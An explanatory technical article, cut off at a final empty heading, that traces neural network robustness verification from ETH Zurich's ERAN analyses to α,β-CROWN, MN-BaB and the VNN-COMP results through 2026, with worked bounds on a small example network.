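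## What did ERAN do when bounds on single neurons were too loose?

DeepPoly proves that the output of the example network is at most 5.5, while the true maximum is 5. Choosing better slopes cannot remove this error, because DeepPoly bounds the ReLUs a and b separately and ignores how the value of one limits the other. Between 2019 and 2021, the SRI Lab developed several ways to account for these dependencies. It released them in one open-source program, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN).

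### What ERAN combined

ERAN handles fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling units. In a residual network, a layer's output also skips ahead to a later layer. The user decides how much computation to spend by choosing an analysis.

| Analysis | Published | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 2018 | Zonotopes |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | One linear bound below and one above each unit |
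| RefineZono | 2019 | DeepZ, with tighter bounds from linear and integer programming |
| RefinePoly | 2019 | DeepPoly, with linear and integer programming and joint constraints on groups of units |
| GPUPoly | 2021 | DeepPoly on graphics processors |

Linear programming (LP) finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, and this is enough to encode a ReLU exactly. For an unstable ReLU y with input x in [l, u], a variable z that must be 0 or 1 selects the case:

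y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

The inequalities force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. In the worst case, the solver still has to try both values of z for every unstable ReLU.

ERAN's complete mode encodes the whole network this way and takes l and u from DeepZ or DeepPoly. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports average times between 1.1 and 111 seconds per property on the collision avoidance networks that Reluplex made a standard test. The other modes are generally incomplete. When a proof fails in any mode, ERAN searches for an adversarial example, so it can return a proof, a counterexample or a failure. ERAN's own bounds stay sound despite rounding errors, but the LP and MILP solver's results are not guaranteed to. The more precise analyses, RefineZono and RefinePoly, use this solver, so their soundness guarantee is weaker than DeepPoly's.

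### Rotations and other geometric changes

Besides the ε-ball, ERAN accepts sets of images in which every pixel may move by up to a given distance, and sets made by rotating, shifting, scaling or shearing an image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), another paper from the lab, explains that these geometric changes are difficult because DeepPoly needs linear constraints on the pixels, and a rotation does not provide any. For the rotated 3, Singh and colleagues had used boxes, which ignore how all pixels change together as the angle changes.

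DeepG, which the lab published in 2019, keeps this dependence by enclosing each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle θ, which is the same for all pixels. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds the lower function.

1. DeepG rotates the image by a number of sampled angles. With LP, it finds the line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them and has the smallest average gap. Between the samples, this line may still be too high.
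2. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range of angles into pieces. On a piece of width w, the gap is at least its value at the midpoint minus Lw/2. DeepG keeps halving the piece where this bound is lowest until the result is precise enough, then lowers the line by the amount that the worst piece requires.

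The upper line works the same way, and ERAN then runs DeepPoly on the enclosed set.

Cohen and colleagues, of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reran DeepG on 100 test images per dataset. On MNIST, for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, split into one-degree ranges, it certified 98% of the images, which was every image the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65%, compared with a standard accuracy of 74%. The proofs took about three and a half minutes per MNIST image and 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, on a slower processor than the SRI Lab had used. Cohen's team also built its own version, Super-DeepG, which replaces the searches in steps 1 and 3 with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified the same percentages in 0.4 seconds per MNIST image and 7.6 seconds per CIFAR-10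 image.

Widening the ranges from one degree to six lowered the certified share on MNIST to 86%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced each line with several connected segments, which follow the pixel's value more closely, and certified 91% with the six-degree ranges.

### The triangle relaxation and the convex barrier

If z in the MILP encoding may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities reduce to three:

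y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

These are the sides of the triangle that DeepPoly starts from, known as the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly drops one of the two lower sides, but an LP solver can keep both. No smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph, so the solver gives the best bound possible for a method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way.

In the example network, the extra side doesn't tighten the bound, because the point that gave DeepPoly its bound of 5.5 (a = 2 and b = 1 at x1 = x2 = 1) also lies inside the triangles.

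Salman and colleagues measured how much the best relaxation of this kind would help on small fully connected and convolutional classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method, LP-ALL, solves two linear programs for each hidden unit to find its lower and upper bounds, then uses the results to build the triangles for the next layer. It then solves one more program for each wrong class to check whether that class could score higher than the correct one. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

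The following results are for an MNIST architecture with two hidden layers of 100 units. The accuracies are converted from the original error rates. The fast method is a backward pass by Wong and Kolter that, like DeepPoly, bounds each ReLU from below with a single line. The MILP solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

| Training | Radius | Certified, fast method | Certified, LP-ALL | Certified, MILP | Empirical robust accuracy |
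|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On the first three networks, LP-ALL proved 9 to 10 percentage points more images robust than the fast method did, but MILP proved another 13 to 27 points. Those additional images are robust, so the triangles must account for at least that much of the remaining gap. The rest is harder to attribute because the solver often ran out of time on these networks, and some of the images it left undecided may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. The problem is much smaller on the last network, which was trained against a bound of the same kind.

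The group also compared the radii they could prove with successful attacks on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest proven radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that made an attack succeed. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller.

Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that it applies to a second family of verifiers, which solve the dual of the optimization problem. One cause they identified is that the relaxation gives each unit its own interval, so the inputs to a layer form a box even when they depend on each other. This happens to s and d in the example.

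### RefineZono: exact bounds where they are affordable

The error at an unstable ReLU also depends on l and u. The area of DeepZ's strip is −ul, so halving both bounds reduces it to a quarter, and if a tighter l is positive, the error disappears. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) used this fact in RefineZono, which runs DeepZ layer by layer but tightens the bounds with a solver before each ReLU layer. In early layers it uses MILP, which accounts for all dependencies between units. In deeper layers, where MILP takes too long, it uses LP with the triangle relaxation.

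The paper's toy network has two inputs in [0, 1], and the goal is to prove that its first output always exceeds its second. DeepZ alone shows that the first output is at least 1.65 and the second is at most 3.6, which is not enough to prove this. For one hidden quantity, x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1, DeepZ gives a lower bound of 0.5, while MILP finds the true minimum, 1. With refined bounds, the first output is at least 3.25 and the second is at most 3, so the proof succeeds.

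Each refinement has a time limit, which doesn't affect soundness because a MILP solver that stops early can still return a valid, if looser, bound. RefineZono prioritizes units with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, where tighter bounds are likely to help most. On a network with nine layers of 200 units, it verified images in 14 minutes, while an earlier MILP-based verifier with looser starting bounds did not finish on them in several days. On small networks, RefineZono can use MILP throughout, which makes it complete.

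### kPoly: two ReLUs at once

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) addressed the lost dependence in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Their verifier, kPoly, divides the unstable ReLUs of a layer into groups of k and relaxes each group jointly. It first uses DeepPoly to bound all sums of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. It then splits the resulting shape into 2ᵏ parts, one for each combination of input signs. Every ReLU is linear within a part, so its output there is exact. kPoly then computes the convex hull of these outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and adds its sides to the linear program as constraints.

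The example network shows what this achieves. Its first two ReLUs have the inputs s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2. Each ranges over [−2, 2], but they cannot both be 2, because s + d = 2·x1 and s − d = 2·x2 also lie in [−2, 2]. The possible pairs (s, d) therefore form a diamond, |s| + |d| ≤ 2, with half the area of the square that the two intervals allow. The kPoly paper illustrates its method on exactly this diamond and obtains the joint constraint

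2a + 2b − s − d ≤ 2.

The inequality is valid because 2·ReLU(t) − t equals |t| for every number t. When a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(d), the left side is therefore |s| + |d|, which is at most 2 everywhere in the diamond.

| Inputs | True a and b | Two triangles allow | Joint constraint also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = x2 = 1, so s = 2, d = 0 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 2, b from 0 to 1 | b = 0 |
| x1 = x2 = 0, so s = d = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | a and b each from 0 to 1 | a + b ≤ 1 |

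The first row contains the point that led to the bound of 5.5, and the joint constraint excludes it. In general, the constraint gives a + b ≤ 1 + (s + d)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2. Together with a ≤ 2 and the upper line for q, this yields

y ≤ 1.5a + 0.5b + 2 = a + 0.5(a + b) + 2 ≤ 2 + 1 + 2 = 5,

the true maximum. The second row shows that the relaxation is still not exact. Any convex set that contains the correct outputs at s = 2 and s = −2 must also contain the point halfway between them, where s = 0 and a = 1.

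Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box around all possible outputs of an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units, at a radius of 0.015. The volume fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single ReLUs to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Because the box has ten dimensions, one for each class score, the drop from single ReLUs to groups of three corresponds to score intervals about eight times narrower on average.

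### PRIMA: many overlapping groups

The time needed to compute exact convex hulls limits kPoly. A group of k ReLUs has k inputs and k outputs, so its hull has 2k dimensions, and the computation time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A group of four ReLUs already takes several minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact hull with an approximate one.

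PRIMA splits the inputs by sign as kPoly does, but it adds the outputs one at a time and merges the parts after each addition, so most of the computation is in fewer dimensions. The merging step computes inequalities that hold for the whole hull but may miss some of its sides. A missing side makes the shape larger, so the result is still sound, and it is exact in up to three dimensions. On one MNIST network, this method was on average 200 times faster than computing exact hulls for groups of three, with a marginal loss of precision.

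Müller and colleagues found it best to use this speed to process many small groups instead of a few large ones. They kept k = 3 and let the groups overlap, so that one ReLU can appear in constraints with many other ReLUs. The approximation also works for sigmoid and tanh, which kPoly could not handle. On a tanh network with 900 units, PRIMA proved robustness for 52 of 98 correctly classified images, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, but PRIMA took 183 seconds on average and DeepPoly took 0.4.

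The table compares PRIMA with kPoly and OptC2V on the first 1,000 test images. OptC2V comes from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) and is also tighter than the triangle relaxation. It still treats one ReLU at a time, but it relates the output to all the units that feed into the ReLU's weighted sum, not just to the sum itself. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of robust images.

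| Network | Radius | Correct | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 510 units, ordinary training | 0.026 | 960 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 1,610 units, ordinary training | 0.015 | 950 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, 34,688 units, DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,852 units, adversarial | 2/255 | 630 | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
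| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units, adversarial | 2/255 | 631 | 459 (346 s) | not run | 483 (176 s) | 613 |

On the first network, DeepPoly proved about 16% of the images and PRIMA 51%. Joint constraints account for only part of this gain, because on fully connected networks PRIMA also tightens the bounds of single units with LP and MILP, as RefineZono does. PRIMA still left 332 images neither proved nor refuted, even though the network has only 510 units.

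PRIMA also bounded the output of a 107,032-neuron steering network for self-driving cars. At a radius of 2/255, it narrowed the average range of possible steering angles from DeepPoly's 19.6 degrees to 16.5, though a car could hardly rely on a steering angle that uncertain.

The competing verifier β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases and runs entirely on GPUs, proved 462 and 493 images robust on the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, more than PRIMA on both. On a third CIFAR-10 network, Müller and colleagues reported 57 of 100 images for PRIMA and 43 for β-CROWN, though ERAN's page lists 50 for PRIMA, with a shorter run time. By then, PRIMA's main bottleneck was its LP solver, which ran on CPUs.

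### GPUPoly: the same bounds, much faster

The lab also worked on making verification faster without changing the relaxation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) moved DeepPoly to graphics processors, which perform thousands of simple operations in parallel. Back-substitution suits them because it amounts to a series of matrix multiplications, with one row of coefficients for each unit being bounded.

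In convolutional networks, however, most of these coefficients are zero. A neuron may depend on a 3 × 3 block in the layer before it and, through that block, on a 4 × 4 block one layer earlier. Standard machine learning libraries also store the zeros, and they ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly calculates where each block lies and multiplies only the coefficients inside it.

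GPUPoly also skips back-substitution where it cannot improve the result. A quick interval pass identifies ReLUs whose inputs are certain to be positive or certain to be negative, which DeepPoly already represents exactly. To remain sound despite rounding errors, GPUPoly stores every coefficient as a small interval, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic.

GPUPoly proves the same properties as DeepPoly. On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its median times were about 900 to 68,000 times shorter than DeepPoly's, according to the paper's table, though the text gives a lower minimum of 190. The largest networks were residual networks for CIFAR-10, tested on 1,000 images.

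| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Correct | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 0.017 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The training method affected run time far more than network size did. Verifying ResNet18 took over 20,000 times longer after adversarial training than after DiffAI training, even though the radius was about 16 times smaller. DiffAI leaves few ReLUs unstable, so GPUPoly can usually stop early. But the networks that were quick to verify were much less accurate. ResNet34, with almost a million neurons, classified only 35.6% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.9%.

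## Why did α,β-CROWN overtake the ETH Zurich tools in VNN-COMP?

ERAN got its tightest bounds from linear and integer programming. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team from several American universities, instead uses DeepPoly-style bounds, which are quick to compute, and splits the problem into cases wherever they are too loose. It has won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2021, when the organisers first ranked the tools. ETH Zurich's entries finished behind it in 2021 and 2022, and the university has not competed since.

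### How the competition works

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that by 2020 there were so many verifiers that practitioners could hardly choose between them. Published comparisons were of limited help, because researchers may tune their own method to the benchmarks they pick. In the competition's first year, eight teams, including ERAN's, ran their tools on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 CPUs, and the organisers named no winner. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team chooses between machines that cost roughly three dollars an hour, some with many CPU cores and others with a graphics processor (GPU) and fewer cores.

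An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with 100 images, and the rules cap the sum of its time limits at six hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the current scoring. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the benchmarks. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and a tool that cannot handle a benchmark misses out on up to 100 points.

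When ETH Zurich competed, the penalty for a wrong answer was only 100 points, and the two fastest tools on each instance earned a small bonus. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that a year later the organisers raised the penalty and dropped the bonus. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, so the ranking reflects engineering effort as well as the quality of the method.

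### The record since 2021

| Year | Tools ranked | First | Second | Third | ETH Zurich's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN and OVAL | ERAN |
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | MN-BaB |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT | none |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | none |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | none |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | none |

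ERAN and OVAL, a tool from the University of Oxford, shared third place in 2021 because their order depended on how the organisers subtracted start-up time. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with a GPU and 3.7 without one. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) give ERAN 581.1 points with a single correction for both modes and 643.4 with a separate correction for each. OVAL had about 582 either way, and α,β-CROWN had just under 780 out of a possible 800.

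In 2022 the SRI Lab paid for the cloud machines on which teams tested their entries and entered a new verifier, MN-BaB. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) lists 1274.9 points for α,β-CROWN, 1017.5 for MN-BaB and 892.4 for VeriNet, from Imperial College London. (These totals must include a thirteenth benchmark that the organisers describe as unscored, since 12 benchmarks yield at most 1,200 points.) ETH Zurich thus moved up a place, but it may not have come closer to the winner, since MN-BaB scored 80% of the winner's total and ERAN had scored 75% or 83%, depending on the correction.

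The lead was larger in 2023, when α,β-CROWN scored 930.9, Marabou 594.1 and PyRAT 585.5. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) ranks eight tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes seven. None of these tools is from ETH Zurich.

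### Where ERAN lost its points

In 2021 ERAN and α,β-CROWN each found 177 counterexamples, so they differed only in how many properties they proved. Across all benchmarks, including an unscored one, α,β-CROWN proved 589 properties and ERAN proved 479.

ERAN was fast on easy instances but fell behind α,β-CROWN where its fast bounds were not enough. On a benchmark of residual networks, ERAN proved 43 properties and earned the full speed bonus on 36 of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 58 and earned the full bonus on only 12. On a benchmark whose perturbation radii were chosen to make every property difficult, ERAN proved 6 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 12. Even on the benchmark that the ERAN team had proposed, ERAN proved 46 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 60.

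ERAN's LP and MILP solver ran on CPUs, and the team reported that the GPU machine's eight virtual CPUs became a bottleneck. ERAN's protection against rounding errors also required four times as many arithmetic operations and used 64-bit numbers, which some GPUs process up to 16 times more slowly than 32-bit ones. α,β-CROWN could use 32-bit numbers without such protection, which accounted for part of its speed but weakened its guarantee.

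A GPU alone did not decide the ranking, since VeriNet ran on CPUs and still finished well ahead of ERAN, which had a GPU. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN both used branch and bound, which systematically splits a problem into cases. OVAL used it too, with bounds taken from β-CROWN. On the seven scored benchmarks that both OVAL and ERAN entered, OVAL scored 581.8 and ERAN 562.8. ERAN drew level overall only because OVAL skipped the residual networks.

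The 2021 winner, α,β-CROWN, also used a MILP solver to tighten the bounds of individual units on four of the eight scored benchmarks. It then continued with branch and bound on the GPU, whereas ERAN used the solver for the final proof too.

### Branch and bound

Let f be the margin by which the correct class wins. The property holds if f is positive on the whole input set. Branch and bound works as follows.

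1. Compute a lower bound on f. If it is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the input set into the part where the ReLU's input is at least zero and the part where it is negative. Within each part, this ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation.
3. Bound f separately on each part, and split again wherever the bound is still not positive.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but better bounds settle cases earlier and keep it down.

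In the example network, with s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2, one split is enough to improve DeepPoly's bound of 5.5, which came from y ≤ 1.5a + 0.5b + 2. Splitting on the sign of d makes b = ReLU(d) exact, while a = ReLU(s) keeps its upper line, 0.5s + 1:

- If d ≥ 0, then b = d, and y ≤ 0.75s + 0.5d + 3.5 = 1.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 3.5 ≤ 5.
- If d < 0, then b = 0, and y ≤ 0.75s + 3.5 = 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 + 3.5 ≤ 5.

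Both cases give the true maximum. Splitting on s would have been a poor choice, because for s ≥ 0 the same calculation gives y ≤ 1.75x1 + 1.25x2 + 2.5, which still reaches 5.5. A verifier therefore needs a rule for choosing which unit to split next. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes BaBSR's top few candidates and tests each with actual bound propagation.

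### α-CROWN: slopes as adjustable numbers

In the example, CROWN chose slopes by the area rule and got the useless bound y ≥ −3. Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a method now called α-CROWN, which treats each lower slope as an adjustable number α between 0 and 1.

With slope α for both a and b, the lower bound on their sum is

a + b ≥ αs + αd = 2αx1 ≥ −2α.

The bound's derivative with respect to α is −2, so a smaller α gives a better bound. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, lowers α until it reaches 0. The bound is then a + b ≥ 0, which is exact, and the next ReLU is no longer unstable. In a real network, the verifier adjusts a very large number of slopes at once. It may not find the best values, but it can stop at any step and still have a sound bound.

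The slopes also affect the bounds l and u of units in the middle of the network. An LP verifier normally computes these bounds once with a faster method and keeps them fixed. α-CROWN can tune them together with the final bound, so it can produce tighter results than a typical LP verifier, even though it uses one lower line per ReLU where LP uses two. But it cannot surpass Salman and colleagues' LP-ALL, so a verifier still needs case splits or joint constraints to get past the convex barrier.

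### β-CROWN: splits inside bound propagation

Case splits cause a difficulty for bound propagation. Consider the case s ≥ 0 in the example, where a equals s. With the lower bounds b ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 from before, back-substitution gives

y ≥ s + 1 = x1 + x2 + 1 ≥ −1.

This is worse than the bound of 1 that DeepPoly had without any split. The value −1 occurs at x1 = x2 = −1, where s = −2, so the point is outside the case s ≥ 0. Back-substitution ends by minimizing over the whole input box and cannot take the condition s ≥ 0 into account. An LP solver can add the condition as another inequality, which is why earlier branch-and-bound verifiers relied on such solvers.

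Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to turn a constraint into a term of the expression being minimized. They choose a number β ≥ 0 and subtract βs. In the case at hand s is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, and a lower bound for the new expression is also valid for y:

y ≥ s + 1 − βs = (1 − β)(x1 + x2) + 1 ≥ 1 − 2|1 − β|.

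Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of −1. Setting β = 1 removes the dependence on the inputs and gives a bound of 1, the true minimum for this case. For a case with s < 0, the verifier adds βs instead. Every split has its own multiplier, and gradient ascent tunes the multipliers along with the slopes. Any non-negative multiplier gives a sound bound. If the bounds of the intermediate units are held fixed, the best values give the same bound as an LP solver that includes all the splits.

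The multipliers also help the verifier discard empty cases. After many splits, some combinations of signs may match no input, which plain bound propagation cannot detect. With multipliers, the bound for such a case can keep rising until it passes zero, and the verifier then drops the case instead of splitting it further.

All this consists of matrix multiplications and gradients, which GPUs and machine learning libraries are built to compute. A GPU can therefore bound many cases at once, while LP solvers are hard to parallelize this way. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues measured speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over LP-based branch and bound. Their method can also be stopped before it settles every case, because the lowest bound among the cases is still valid for the whole problem. Stopped early, it reached higher certified accuracy than a verifier based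 on semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation that needs much more computation, in about a thousandth of the time.

### MN-BaB and cutting planes

ETH Zurich responded with MN-BaB, which Claudio Ferrari and colleagues published in 2022. It also combines branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs, and adds the joint constraints on groups of ReLUs that the lab had developed for kPoly and PRIMA. ERAN passed these constraints to an LP solver, while MN-BaB uses Lagrange multipliers to include them in bound propagation.

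The joint constraint from kPoly, 2a + 2b − s − d ≤ 2, shows why this is attractive. The quantity 2 + s + d − 2a − 2b is never negative, so adding a quarter of it to DeepPoly's upper bound on y is sound:

y ≤ 1.5a + 0.5b + 2 + 0.25(2 + s + d − 2a − 2b) = a + 0.5x1 + 2.5 ≤ x1 + 0.5x2 + 3.5 ≤ 5.

One constraint thus gives the exact maximum without any split. In a large network, a joint constraint applies to every case the verifier still has to examine, so it can save many splits. However, finding the constraint takes time, and MN-BaB does this on the CPU.

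In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB settled 812 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 950. Both tools found 227 counterexamples, so they differed only in proofs, with 585 for MN-BaB and 723 for α,β-CROWN. ERAN and α,β-CROWN had also differed only in proofs the year before. On large residual networks MN-BaB came fairly close, with 60 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 69, but on an image segmentation network it had 19 to α,β-CROWN's 39. MN-BaB gave no wrong answers.

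The reason MN-BaB stayed behind is less clear, since it now had the same basic design. The competition compares whole programs, each tuned by its own team, and does not test their components separately. One likely factor is that α,β-CROWN also gained extra constraints that year through an extension called GCP-CROWN. These were cutting planes, which are inequalities used in integer programming to remove part of a relaxation but none of the values that can really occur. Joint ReLU constraints are therefore one kind of cutting plane. GCP-CROWN obtained its cutting planes from a MILP solver. Brix and colleagues credit ERAN's 2021 entry with introducing such additional constraints to the competition.

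The winning team kept improving its tool after ETH Zurich had left. In 2023 it extended branch and bound from ReLU to other non-linear functions. In 2024 it added BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from cases already proved and needs no outside solver. If the verifier has proved the case in which one ReLU is active and another inactive, any remaining counterexample must have a different combination. The MILP encoding has variables z₁ and z₂ for these units, which are 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so the constraint is z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0. This inequality helps to tighten the bounds in other cases. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes parts of a case that are already proved. According to the team, it reduced problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

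### What the winner owes to DeepPoly

α,β-CROWN centres on the back-substitution that CROWN and Zurich's DeepPoly introduced independently. α-CROWN extends this method directly by making the slopes adjustable.

Branch and bound comes from combinatorial optimization, and Bunel and colleagues had formulated network verification as a branch-and-bound problem in 2018, before DeepPoly appeared. The multipliers of β-CROWN come from optimization theory and solve a problem that arises from splitting ReLUs into cases, which DeepPoly never does. Zurich's influence is clearer for joint constraints, since kPoly and PRIMA showed how much such constraints could help, although GCP-CROWN and BICCOS find their inequalities by other means.

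SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier from RWTH Aachen University, entered the 2026 competition and gives a rough idea of how much the bounds achieve by themselves. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN but has no branch and bound. On the main set of benchmarks, it found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. The comparison exaggerates the effect of branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes, MILP and years of tuning. Still, SuperSimple came much closer to the winner in counterexamples than in proofs, the same pattern as in ERAN's result five years earlier.

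### Vibecheck and the 2026 result

The 2026 competition had a regular track of 24 benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and an extended track of six others.

| Tool | Regular track | Extended track | Instances settled, regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 |
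| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | – | 2,637 |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the closest of these to the SRI Lab's original approach. It is an abstract interpretation tool built on zonotopes, the shapes AI2 and DeepZ used. It too now splits ReLUs into cases and runs on GPUs.

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes on a person's instructions. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding". He is one of the competition's organisers and had been entering a conventionally written verifier, nnenum, since 2020. In 2026 nnenum finished eleventh, with 489.3 points.

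Most of Vibecheck's methods were already in the literature. Ladner and colleagues list bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP, slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN, and a GPU solver for branch and bound that its developers call "maybe new". The result is therefore stronger evidence about implementation than about theory. Two people with a programming agent took two months to nearly match the score of α,β-CROWN, which had grown out of a series of papers and five years of competition entries by a large team.

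## Which networks can be verified today, and how far can the verdict be trusted?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every instance on both a drone controller with 275 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. It failed on some networks of sizes in between, so parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. A verdict of "proved" still needs scrutiny, because verifiers have bugs, computers round numbers, and a correct proof may cover less than its users assume.

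### What the benchmarks contain

The table shows eight of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, with the results of the highest-scoring tool on each. Vibecheck scored highest on Tiny ImageNet, and α,β-CROWN scored highest or tied for highest on the others. A refuted instance is one for which the tool found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Open |
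|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid models | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
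| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On the ACAS Xu benchmark, Reluplex's verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

In the drone benchmark, the verifier has to prove that the controller is stable. It does this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a value to each state of the system. If the controller ensures that this value keeps falling, the system comes to rest. The power-grid networks predict how to run an electricity grid for a given demand, and the verifier checks that the predictions don't violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line, by more than a set tolerance. The image generators draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested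 distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate has to stay close to the requested one.

An instance counts as settled whether a tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. On the image generators, 12 of the 20 settled instances were counterexamples. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which restrict weights or activations to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The results are also not certified accuracies, because the people who propose a benchmark select its instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify.

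### Why parameter count misleads

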